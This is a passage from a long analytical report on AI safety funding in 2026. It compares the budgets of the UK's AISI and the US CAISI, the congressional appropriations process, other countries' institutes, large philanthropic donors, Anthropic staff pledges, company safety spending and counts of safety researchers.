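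Both have a point. AISI did drop bias as a topic, and people who care about it lost a well-funded public body that might have studied it. But research on keeping advanced systems under control continued after the renaming. Alignment, control and autonomy were on AISI's list in June 2026, and the Alignment Project began five months after the name changed. The growing demand for help with cyber attacks is probably a bigger threat to the kind of safety research discussed here than the new name is, because it draws on the same staff.

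AISI also struggles to match what its staff could earn elsewhere. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, left for Resolution, which Coefficient Giving funds, so AISI now competes for staff with philanthropists as well as companies. Its defenders reply that it still attracts good people. According to Mint, many of AISI's technical staff took a pay cut to join, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also count recruitment among its successes.

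AISI also has to keep the people it recruits, since an institute can hire well and still lose staff after a year or two, just as they become most useful. Giving 100 technical staff a raise of £100,000 each would cost about £14 million a year with pensions and tax. That is around a third of the extra £40 million a year on the three-year reading of the Budget, so AISI could afford it. Persuading the Treasury, which has to approve the highest civil-service salaries, would probably be harder.

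## What limits government funding in the United States and elsewhere?

The American counterpart of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has about a ninth of AISI's budget. It received $10 million in each of the three fiscal years through September 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025 without changing its funding.

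### An authorisation isn't money

Congress normally funds a programme in two steps. One law authorises the programme, setting out its purpose and how much Congress may spend on it. A second law, the appropriation, supplies the money, and Congress has to pass a new one every year. The amount appropriated can be much smaller than the amount authorised. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised about $15.6 billion for the NSF in 2024, but Congress appropriated about $9 billion.

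Congress has funded CAISI without passing a law that specifically authorises it. CAISI is an office inside NIST, which Congress funds through a yearly act for commerce, justice and science. In a statement that accompanies the act, lawmakers direct how NIST should divide some of the money. For 2026, they set a minimum for NIST's AI research ("no less than $55,000,000") and a maximum for CAISI ("up to $10,000,000"), according to Federal Budget IQ, which quotes the statement.

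A bill, H.R. 9363, would give CAISI its own law, authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, and change the name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if it passes, CAISI will get only what Congress appropriates.

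The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise the sum to $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment, admitting that nobody could yet know the right figure. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it. The chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure but didn't want to endanger the bill.

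Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains that the $20 million matches a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, and that a procedural rule keeps bills below such ceilings. The figure was not based on an estimate of what CAISI needs. Obernolte has also drafted a much broader AI bill with the Democrat Lori Trahan, which would authorise $100 million. That bill would also override many state AI laws, a provision most Democrats oppose.

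### The budget for fiscal 2027

The Trump administration wants to spend more on CAISI too. Its request for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, would add about $16 million and bring CAISI to $27 million, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the new total at $28 million, probably because it includes a $947,000 adjustment, mostly for inflation. That adjustment is for all of NIST's AI work, but *NIST Budget Update* seems to count it entirely toward CAISI.

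This is the only increase in a request that would cut NIST's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million. Two-thirds of the cut comes from not repeating one-off projects that Congress added in 2026. *House Republicans Propose Cutting Science Budgets, but by Less than Trump* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that the administration justifies the rest by citing "wasteful spending" and accusing the agency of a "radical climate agenda".

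| | NIST in total | NIST's laboratory programmes, which include CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, as enacted | $1,847 million | $844 million |
| 2027, administration's request | $854 million | $729 million |
| 2027, House bill | $1,300 million | $725 million |
| 2027, Senate draft | $1,100 million | No figure |

The House total is higher than the administration's because it keeps a $175 million programme for small manufacturers and includes $275 million for local projects. The House amount for the laboratories is about $4 million below the request and 14% below the 2026 level. The House could still give CAISI the full $27 million, but NIST would have to take the difference from its other laboratory work.

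These totals don't show how much either chamber would give CAISI. The Senate figure comes from the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, which lists AI among several fields the money should support and has no line for CAISI.

Neither bill is close to becoming law. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version 32 to 28 in May (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its draft on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year.

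Congress hadn't passed any of the regular appropriations bills for fiscal year 2027 when the year began. A stopgap law runs until 11 December, largely at 2026 levels, according to a congressional analysis described in The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request*. At its 2026 rate, CAISI gets about $2 million for the ten weeks the law covers, compared with about $5.3 million under the $27 million budget.

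The wait may be much longer than ten weeks. On 20 November the law firm Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) described the talks as deadlocked and a shutdown as increasingly possible. Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, wants another stopgap into early 2027, when her party takes over the Senate and will have more say in the final bills. An unrelated dispute over defence spending and a war is holding up the extra money that both parties and the White House say they want to give CAISI.

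### Nine times or six times?

Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. It counts $15 million for CAISI this year, which is the $10 million appropriation plus half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies replace old computer systems. AISI's published budget of £66 million, or about $88 million, is 5.9 times $15 million and nearly nine times the appropriation alone.

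CAISI can use the loaned money, so six is a fair ratio for comparing this year's resources. Nine is better for comparing what the two governments have decided to pay, because the loan is temporary. Both ratios will soon be out of date. The right-hand column assumes that AISI's extra £120 million covers three years.

| CAISI's yearly budget | AISI at $88 million (2025/26) | AISI at $133 million (from April 2027) |
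|---|---|---|
| $10 million, the 2026 appropriation | 8.8 times as large | 13 times |
| $15 million, with half of the loan | 5.9 times | 8.9 times |
| $20 million, as in H.R. 9363 | 4.4 times | 6.7 times |
| $27 million, the administration's request | 3.3 times | 4.9 times |
| $100 million, Obernolte's estimate | 0.9 times | 1.3 times |

Even if Congress appropriated the full $20 million in H.R. 9363, CAISI would be further behind AISI than it was in 2025/26 on Transformer's measure.

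CAISI's staff numbers are harder to find than its budget. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists the equivalent of 82 full-time staff for all of its AI work, at $56 million. At the same cost per person, CAISI's budget would pay for about 16 people. Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. If that comparison uses AISI's 100 technical staff, CAISI has at most about 33. It seems likely that CAISI has between 16 and 33 staff, so the 34 new posts in the administration's request could double or even triple that number.

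Those posts would come with about $470,000 each, though much of that would presumably pay for computing, contracts and overheads. NIST expects the new staff to do only 25 full-time years of work in the first year because hiring takes time, and a late appropriation would reduce that further.

### Limits that aren't about money

The experts CAISI needs can easily earn more at private companies. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House science committee in July that CAISI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", meaning a few years in government between other jobs. He added that this takes money. H.R. 9363 would also cap the number of "critical technical experts" that CAISI can hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment as well, because he didn't know what the right number was.

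Recruiting also depends on whether candidates expect to be allowed to do the job. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns was a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic. Transformer, which doesn't report an official reason, attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to that company. If a past job at Anthropic can disqualify a candidate, CAISI has lost access to many of the people who know most about testing frontier models. His removal after four days may also discourage others from leaving well-paid jobs for a temporary government post.

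In May the Department of Commerce took down, without explanation, the part of its website that described CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models. CAISI could leave out the details of a model's hacking abilities and still publish the rest of an assessment, if the concern is that those details might help attackers.

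The halt also contradicts the administration's own budget request. About $5 million of the extra money is for research on frontier models and "publishing of evaluations", meant to promote AI that protects free speech and American values. Unless the policy changes, Congress would pay for reports that CAISI isn't allowed to release. Unpublished tests can still inform officials and help a company fix its model, but outside researchers can't check the methods or build on the results.

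Even inside the government, CAISI's findings seem to have little effect on decisions. In 2026 the administration put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI appears to have tested Mythos a few days before it went offline, and its head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. According to Transformer, though, the decision came out of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including the treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and the former AI adviser David Sacks. CAISI also had only a marginal role in the decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

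This account of CAISI's troubles comes mainly from Transformer, which Coefficient Giving funds. Two unnamed people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that the centre was testing frontier models as before. So the political trouble has limited who leads CAISI and who sees its results, but apparently hasn't stopped the testing.

### Is there a case for keeping CAISI small?

Nobody at the science committee's June meeting seems to have argued for $10 million, but there are reasons to doubt that $100 million would achieve ten times as much.

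A bigger budget might not make CAISI much more useful, partly because no company or agency has to act on its findings. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects that with $20 million the centre could do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better". It would produce more test results, but officials could still ignore them. CAISI also already has some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. A small group like this may be more useful than a large one hired quickly on government pay. Some of the extra work could also duplicate that of AISI, which tests many of the same American models and has an agreement to share its research.

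AISI's record is evidence against the first of these arguments. AISI can't compel companies either, but they act on its results. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. AISI also has more money and more people than CAISI. The comparison isn't conclusive, because CAISI may pass on findings that companies agree to keep quiet.

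Relying on Britain also looks risky because the White House reportedly asked AISI to wait for new models until the US government had tested them. If that becomes normal, a small CAISI would slow testing in both countries, since its few dozen staff would have to test every model before AISI's team of more than a hundred could start.

On balance, the arguments for growth are stronger, but they support starting with something like the $27 million request. NIST can probably fill 34 posts in a year or two. A jump to $100 million would mean hiring hundreds of people for a centre whose director can lose his job within a week, and some of the money might go to contractors because they are easier to find.

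Some members of Congress think CAISI should not be in NIST. H.R. 9363 orders a study of whether to move it to another Commerce office or make it a separate agency within the department. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State instead. Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with warning that a profitable product is dangerous. The Department of Energy has supercomputers and experience with nuclear secrets, so a move there could give CAISI some of what AISI gets from Britain's public computers and intelligence agencies. But the move would take time, and a new department wouldn't protect CAISI from the White House.

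### Institutes in other countries

Few other governments have announced sums close to Britain's. Most of the figures below are what governments committed when they set up each body, so current budgets may differ.

| Government | Body | Money or staff announced |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years, in the 2024 federal budget |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million, in late 2025 |
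| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, which became the country's AI safety institute in 2024 | S$50 million for the centre, in 2022 |
| European Union | AI Office | More than 125 staff |

Canada's C$10 million a year is about US$7 million, which is less than CAISI's funding in total but more per head of population. Singapore's funding began before its institute existed and also covers other research on trust in digital systems, such as protecting privacy when organisations share data.

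Unlike the others, the European office works mostly on regulation rather than research. It oversees the EU's AI Act and can demand access to a general-purpose model to test it, which neither AISI nor CAISI can do. Probably only a small part of its staff would count under the narrow definition of safety research.

Japan put its institute inside an agency that promotes information technology, and South Korea put its institute inside a state research institute for electronics. As with CAISI, this makes an institute cheap to start because the host already has offices, lawyers and a payroll. It also makes the real cost hard to see, since staff may work for both the host and the institute. China relies even more on existing institutions. Its counterpart, launched in 2025, is a network of universities, think tanks and state laboratories, so it has no single budget to compare with AISI's.

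### What makes government money slow, and what makes it last

In June 2026, before the House had voted on the 2027 budget, NIST was preparing its request for 2028. That money can't arrive before October 2027, at least sixteen months later, and a stopgap budget could delay it by several more months. AI companies release new models every few months, so NIST has to guess several model generations ahead what CAISI will need to test. The loan from the modernisation fund was one way to get money outside this cycle, but it covers only two years.

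The same slowness protects programmes from cuts. When Congress can't agree, a stopgap usually continues last year's spending, so CAISI keeps its $10 million but can't grow. Congress has also refused many of the cuts the administration wanted. In the 2026 act, it rejected a proposed $150 million cut to NIST's research and standards work. The act passed the House by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Passes FY 2026 Commerce, Justice & Science Appropriations Bill*, but not until January, more than three months into the fiscal year it funded.

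Funding for university researchers could vary more than CAISI's. For 2027 the administration requested about $4 billion for the NSF, while the House bill provides $7 billion and the Senate draft $8.8 billion. The difference between the highest and lowest figures is 480 times CAISI's appropriation. Very little of the NSF's budget goes to AI safety, but a professor who hopes for a three-year grant can't know whether the agency will make half as many awards next year. The House science committee has voted 29 to 0 to establish in law the National AI Research Resource, a pilot scheme that shares computing with academics. That would help with the computing problem described earlier, but only if Congress appropriates the money.

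Outside pressure may help a little. In April, the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 25 other organisations asked the House to raise funding for NIST and CAISI. The signatories included universities, the software company Workday and the safety laboratory FAR.AI. The letter didn't name a sum, and three weeks later the House committee's bill still cut funding for NIST's laboratories. ARI has received money from Open Philanthropy, so donors sometimes fund campaigns for more government spending.

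Britain's system lets AISI plan four years at a time, which makes it easier to offer permanent jobs or start long studies. CAISI has to plan one year at a time, and often doesn't know its budget until well into that year. H.R. 9363 would help by establishing CAISI in law. A president can currently close or merge it without asking Congress, but once it was established in law, abolishing it would take another law. That added security may matter more to recruits than the additional $10 million.

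But permanence alone wouldn't have stopped the White House from removing Burns or withholding the assessments from the public, since it did both without changing the budget. To prevent a repeat, Congress would also have to write CAISI's independence into the law, for example by giving the director a fixed term and requiring CAISI to publish its results unless it can show that a particular detail is dangerous.

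## How do donors and governments compare in 2026?

Britain's AISI and America's CAISI have about $95 million between them in 2026, including CAISI's loan. Coefficient Giving reports committing $352 million to AI safety in August 2026 alone. In 2016, the entire field spent $6.56 million.

### How a few donors came to supply most of the money

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, started funding AI safety in 2015, when very few other philanthropists took the subject seriously. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), there were few people to fund at first and little agreement about what work would help. Coefficient therefore paid mainly for training and new research centres, including $250,000 in 2019 for a student project at Stanford that grew into MATS.

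The field was so small that one rich couple could become its main supporters without spending much of their fortune. According to figures in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Dustin Moskovitz was worth about $10 billion in early 2026. One percent of that, $100 million, is about eleven times the forecast for the whole field in 2017.

Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund followed in 2019. Manifund lists its annual totals as $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. The total rose to $64 million in 2026 because Moskovitz contributed $29 million, while Tallinn's own $34 million was about the same as the year before. Funding from the second-largest independent source of the early years has therefore stayed roughly flat while funding from the largest has grown, though Tallinn also gives outside this round.

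In February 2022, FTX's charitable arm opened a rival to both, the Future Fund. Within months, it had promised more than $100 million for work on AI, pandemics and other long-term risks. FTX went bankrupt that November, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was later sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud. Some nonprofits had made plans around grants that never arrived, and others risked having to return grants they had already received to FTX's creditors.

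That month Open Philanthropy invited applications from both groups, but told them not to assume it would fund them. It had also paused most of its own grants for long-term risks. It said it would still honour existing commitments, prevent serious disruption to its core grantees and consider urgent requests, especially small ones. Others could apply, but staff mostly wouldn't look at their proposals until the pause ended. An AI safety group that had lost its FTX money might therefore get no quick answer from the largest remaining funder.

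The collapse made the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy, which acknowledged in 2025 that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding". Its commitments to technical safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 the organization, now called Coefficient Giving, said it was on track for more than $1 billion.

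Coefficient Giving also publishes a narrower count for its technical safety team, which gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. Both counts grew quickly, so the growth doesn't come only from adding more kinds of work to the total.

In March 2026 Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically this year, because some staff would be busy helping to start organisations that could absorb more money later. By September the forecast for the year was nearly three times the 2025 total. Coefficient's leaders had come to expect powerful AI sooner, and they wanted organisations to be ready to take money from other rich donors. They had also made approval easier, so a typical grant now needs the agreement of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving says its main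 limit is now staff time.

The $1 billion probably excludes biosecurity, because Coefficient's announcement gives a separate biosecurity total of more than $150 million so far in 2026. Manifund, however, reads the $1 billion as covering all catastrophic risks. If Manifund is right, the AI figure is closer to $850 million.

A $10 billion fortune couldn't support that rate for long, because the couple also pay for global health, animal welfare and other causes. But donors other than the couple's foundation supplied more than $200 million of the $1 billion that Coefficient directed to all causes in 2025. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, and KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the couple moved that stake to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025. It isn't public whether the stake pays for any of the new grants.

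### What the other large donors have paid and what they plan

By Manifund's figures, Coefficient supplied 72% of the listed funders' money in 2025 and is projected to supply 54% in 2026. This reduced dependence on one funder relies on plans by the OpenAI Foundation, Longview and Macroscopic to give more. If all three repeat what they gave in 2025, Coefficient's share stays at 72%.

The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, and Manifund estimates it will give $250 million in 2026. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the foundation's "AI resilience" programme. In June, he wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. It had not published a list of them by 1 November. Model safety is one of the programme's four areas, so an equal split would give model safety about $33 million.

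OpenAI says the foundation's $1 billion pledge also covers life sciences, jobs and community programmes. The foundation counts grant agreements once it approves them, so it could reach the target with much of the money still unpaid.

Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 total. A later job advertisement gave a figure of over $75 million, but that included causes besides AI. The $200 million figure for 2026 comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. In newer material, Longview promised only that 2026 would be "substantially bigger" than 2025.

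Macroscopic gave about $30 million in 2025. It plans to give up to $100 million in 2026, including money for animal welfare and work on reasoning and democracy. Astralis had "mobilized" more than $60 million by August and hoped to reach $100 million by December. It isn't clear whether "mobilized" means granted or raised from donors. Astralis separately plans to grant $100 million in 2027, which suggests some of the 2026 money may be for later.

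The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figure is more certain because the fund has published recommendations for 115 grants. Even so, the total fell by about $1.4 million in two weeks as the fund revised the list.

Smaller funders' announcements can be a poor guide to what they spend each year. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of crypto entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund says this seems not to have happened, and the promise no longer appears on the fund's website. In September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years, which is between about €7 million and €17 million a year, depending on how fast his foundation spends it.

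### When will AI company staff start giving?

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, which gave a market price to the shares its staff had promised to charity. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three separate pools of money, none reserved for AI safety.

| Pool | Approximate value | What could delay or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | No timetable for giving it away |
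| Shares pledged by employees, with the company's match | $76 billion at $95 a share | Most holders can't sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| The seven founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion at $83 a share | Not legally binding, and a wait of up to a year |

The value of the first two pools depends heavily on the share price. TechCrunch valued them at about $156 billion on the Thursday the shares began trading. By the following Monday, the same shares were worth about $144 billion. The drop was twelve times the amount Coefficient expects to commit this year.

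The employees' money is the most likely to reach safety research. Anthropic adds three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving staff, and one for each share pledged by newer staff. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports that the company has reserved more than 550 million shares to meet pledges made before 30 September, worth about $48 billion at $87.64 each. This reserve makes the match much more certain than the founders' promise, which they can revoke. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of the employees' money would go to organisations linked to effective altruism and to AI safety.

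At $87.64 a share, the pledged and matched shares are worth about $70 billion. The amount that reaches AI safety each year is much harder to estimate because it depends on how quickly donors pay out and how much they give to other causes.

| Paid out each year | Share going to AI safety | AI safety funding per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | $70 million |
| 5% | 10% | $350 million |
| 10% | 25% | $1.75 billion |

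The low case is less than AISI's budget, while the high case is well above Coefficient's total for 2026. Giving may start slowly. Many donors will use donor-advised funds, which give them an immediate tax deduction but have no yearly payout requirement. David Callahan, who edits the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give modestly at first, though he expected Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually. But staff who expect AI to change the world within a few years have a reason to give faster.

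In another widely shared estimate, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe calculated that the leading American AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving, KSL reports. One percent of that would match what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025. But many likely donors also care about malaria or farm animals, and some safety groups, such as METR, restrict what they accept from people at AI companies.

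Very little of this belongs in a total for 2026. Employees could sell up to $6 billion of shares to investors in February, so some have had cash to donate. No public record shows how much went to safety research.

### Company safety teams and gifts in kind

AI companies may spend more on safety research than any donor, but outsiders can't check. McAleese's 2023 estimate for four companies was $32 million a year. The companies are much larger now, and Coefficient Giving says safety staff at the big ones can earn millions of dollars a year.

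Anthropic has about 5,300 employees. If 5% of them do safety research and each costs $600,000, the company spends about $160 million a year on it. If 10% do and each costs $2 million, it spends about $1.1 billion. The percentages are only illustrations, since Anthropic doesn't publish its safety research budget. If the other leading companies together spend the same amount as Anthropic, the total is between about $320 million and $2.1 billion a year.

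Company spending on safety would be hard to measure even if companies opened their accounts. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and a better product, so a company can classify the same researcher under safety or product development. The computing for a large experiment may also cost more than the whole team's salaries. For these reasons, the table below lists company safety teams separately.

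Companies' outside giving is easier to trace, though little of it pays for safety research. Canelakes lists $200 million from Anthropic for studying AI's effects on work, $150 million for a fellowship that places people in nonprofits, and $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Only the donation to Public First Action is directly about safety, and it funds advocacy rather than research.

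Nvidia's $250 million gift of computing to British researchers averages $50 million a year over five years. At the $2.50 per chip-hour used earlier, that would keep about 2,300 high-end chips running all year.

News reports sometimes mix such gifts with public spending. The summary of TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million in a 'world first'* says that Britain will invest £200 million in its new AI biosecurity laboratory. According to the article itself, the government is providing £100 million, and the £200 million is the value of the AI companies' credits. The comparison excludes both sums because they are for biosecurity.

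### From commitments to yearly spending

Comparing Coefficient's commitments with AISI's yearly budget of $80 million requires an estimate of how much Coefficient's grantees can spend in 2026. Most of its large grants have no known term, so the table assumes they all last equally long and includes money left over from 2024 and 2025.

| Assumption | Coefficient's total for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Count everything when committed | $1 billion |
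| Two-year grants starting each January | $676 million |
| Three-year grants starting each January | $506 million |
| Three-year grants starting each July | $340 million |

The last row is a cautious estimate. It assumes that grantees spend only a sixth of the 2026 commitments in 2026, and it excludes anything left from 2023.

The next table compares the funders, with pounds converted at $1.33. Some money appears twice because funders give to one another. The last two rows are separate because one is a guess and the other isn't cash.

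| Payer | Headline sum | Per year | What it covers | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion | $340 million to $1 billion | Technical safety, security and field-building | Medium |
| OpenAI Foundation | $130 million to $250 million | Same, terms unknown | Model safety, biological and cyber threats, young people | Low |
| Longview | $200 million | Same, terms unknown | Mostly AI | Low |
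| Macroscopic | Up to $100 million | Same, terms unknown | AI, animal welfare, democracy | Low |
| Astralis | About $100 million | Same, terms unknown | AI safety and governance, mainly in Europe and Asia | Medium |
| AISI | $320 million over four years | $80 million | Testing, security and alignment | High |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | Same, terms unknown | Mostly reducing the risk of human extinction from AI | High |
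| AI Forge | $40 million, period unknown | $40 million at most | University research | Low |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | $78 million | $20 million over four years | Mathematical tools for safe AI | Medium |
| CAISI | $10 million, plus a loan | $10 million to $15 million | Testing and standards | High |
| Small donors, 2025 | No figure | About $6 million | Gifts of up to about $10,000 | Low |
| **Company safety teams** | No figure | $320 million to $2.1 billion | Companies' own researchers | Very low |
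| **Nvidia's computing** | $250 million over five years | $50 million | British research on AI agents | Medium |

AISI's rank depends heavily on the method. By headline sum, its four-year budget of $320 million is second among the cash payers. By annual amount, it is sixth, behind the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis, but the figures for those four are mostly plans. If only published budgets and grants count, AISI is second again, followed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund with $63 million in recommended grants. Longview and Macroscopic have no published total for 2026.

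If the extra British money is spread over three years, it will raise AISI's funding to about $133 million a year from April 2027. That would put AISI ahead of Macroscopic and Astralis even if both carried out their plans in full and then kept their funding at that level.

The public would have to make 800,000 gifts of $100 every year to match AISI's $80 million. Matching Coefficient's $1 billion would take 10 million gifts, or a gift from about one in thirteen American households. Coefficient's commitments in August alone equal 3.5 million such gifts. Matching CAISI's $10 million would take 100,000 gifts. A very successful national charity might conceivably attract that many, but no AI safety appeal has come close.

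Safety funding is small compared with what companies spend on building AI. Manifund's estimates for private funders in 2026 come to about $1.85 billion, and the government programmes in the table bring the total to roughly $2 billion. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives the four companies' planned capital spending, which is about $360 for every dollar of safety funding. Not all of it is for AI, but much of it pays for the data centres that AI needs. Adding Nvidia's gift and the highest guess for company safety teams would bring safety funding to just under 0.6% of the $725 billion.

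### Which comparisons hold however the money is counted?

Coefficient outspends AISI and CAISI combined under every method tried here. The most cautious estimate of its yearly spending, $340 million, is more than three times their combined $95 million. If only technical safety counts, and its share of Coefficient's AI safety giving stays at the 2025 level of 45%, the total on the slowest payment schedule is about $140 million. That is still more than both institutes' entire budgets combined, including their work on testing and security.

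The result also does not depend on trusting Coefficient's announcements. Its incomplete public database lists grants of $324 million for the main AI fund in 2025 and $241 million so far in 2026. Those grants alone would provide about $148 million this year on the slowest schedule.

Donors will still provide more than governments in 2027, despite the British increase. On the most generous reading, AISI will have about $160 million a year, and CAISI will have $27 million if Congress grants the administration's request. If Coefficient reaches $1 billion this year, its existing commitments would pay out roughly $480 million in 2027 on the slowest schedule, even if it made no new grants.

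The gap is recent, however. In 2024 Coefficient committed $168 million, while AISI had about $67 million a year and CAISI $10 million. Coefficient's technical team accounted for only $46 million of its total, less than the two institutes' combined budgets. Two years ago it was therefore reasonable, on some definitions, to assume that governments paid the most.

AISI also clearly receives more than small donors give. The highest estimate for small donors in 2025 was about $14 million, less than the $24 million or so that AISI probably spends on alignment and control alone. It isn't certain that CAISI receives more, because its $10 million appropriation falls between the best guess and the highest estimate for small donors.

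It is less certain that Coefficient outspends all governments combined. Government programmes with published figures total about $180 million if we include Canada's institute and Australia's, counting Australia's whole sum as one year's spending. That is below Coefficient's $340 million but above its $140 million for technical safety. China, Japan and South Korea don't publish comparable budgets, and a wide definition of AI safety research would add a lot of ordinary university research.

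The biggest unknown is how much the companies spend. The lowest guess for the cost of their safety teams is about equal to the most cautious count of Coefficient's grants, and the highest is twice Coefficient's headline figure. The companies could settle the question by publishing how many people work on safety and how much computing those people use.

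## Does more money produce more researchers?

AI safety has gained many researchers since 2022, but their number has probably grown much more slowly than the money. McAleese, who made one of the funding estimates described earlier, also made the best-known counts of people. He estimated about 400 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one) for 2022, including 300 in technical work, and 1,100 for 2025, including 600 in technical work.

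Both totals are sums of estimates for individual organisations. In 2022 McAleese relied mainly on staff pages, but he also asked employees and checked publications and LinkedIn. In 2025 he found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites. He estimated, for example, that Anthropic had 40 technical safety staff and Redwood Research had 10.

### How fast is the field growing?

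Growth from 300 to 600 in three years is 26% a year, but McAleese gives 21% for technical staff. He got that figure by fitting one curve to every year from 2010 to 2025. The field grew slowly for the first ten of those years and quickly afterwards, so a single curve understates recent growth.

The 26% may be too high because it comes from comparing two different lists. The 2022 list had about 20 technical organisations, while the 2025 list has 39 that existed by the end of 2022. McAleese had allowed for about 80 people outside his first list, probably including some from the missing groups, but part of the increase must still come from better searching. These rates are also sensitive to the data. His 2022 curve rose by 28% a year, yet it predicted only 484 technical staff for 2025, compared with 620 on the new list.

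The count of non-technical staff rose from 100 to 500, or 71% a year, but much of that increase comes from a change of definition. The first count covered researchers, while the second also includes 50 people at the European AI Office, which mostly regulates, 20 at the campaign group PauseAI and 15 at Open Philanthropy. Another 25 work at a Cambridge research centre where, according to a member of staff, perhaps a quarter of the work concerns the relevant risks. Some of the growth is real, since the number of academics who list AI governance as a field on Google Scholar rose from 45 to over 300. The technical count is still much better for comparison with funding.

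### Who is missing from the count?

The technical list has some plain errors. It lists Apart Research, which runs research sprints for newcomers, once with 10 staff and again with 40. It gives AISI 50 technical staff, but AISI claims more than 100. It gives Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI 10, but a researcher there put the number at about 18. Correcting all three would raise the total from 620 to between 638 and 668, depending on which Apart entry is wrong.

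The omissions are probably larger. McAleese counted people at organisations he recognised as working on AI safety, so he left out professors who study the same problems under another name. Several Chinese institutes are missing too. The list has 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. Anthropic alone now has about 265 if 5% of its staff work on safety, which was the previous section's lower guess. The list may also overcount, since it includes 20 people at MATS and 18 at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, many of whom presumably support other people's research.

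The true number of technical researchers in 2025 could therefore plausibly have been 1,000. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. Applying a year of growth to McAleese's figure of 600 gives about 730 at 21% and 760 at 26%.

### Money per researcher

Coefficient's commitments to technical safety, security and field-building rose about sixfold from 2024 to 2026. If the number of researchers grew 21% a year, it would rise only 1.46-fold over the same period, and commitments per researcher would rise about fourfold. The table uses the 2025 count of researchers and applies the 21% rate to estimate the counts for 2024 and 2026.

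| Year | Coefficient's commitments | Technical staff | Commitments per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | about 500 | $340,000 |
| 2025 | $351 million | 600 | $585,000 |
| 2026 | $1 billion | about 730 | $1.4 million |

The last column shows how much faster the money grew than the likely number of people. It isn't the cost of a researcher, because Coefficient doesn't pay the safety staff at AI companies or at AISI, and its money also pays for training and security work.

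Much of the 2026 money is for later years. Under the slowest payment schedule in the previous section, Coefficient's grantees spend $340 million this year, or about $470,000 per technical researcher. New organisations also need time to hire. The $160 million for Resolution is about a sixth of the year's commitments, and most of the people it will pay have probably not joined yet.

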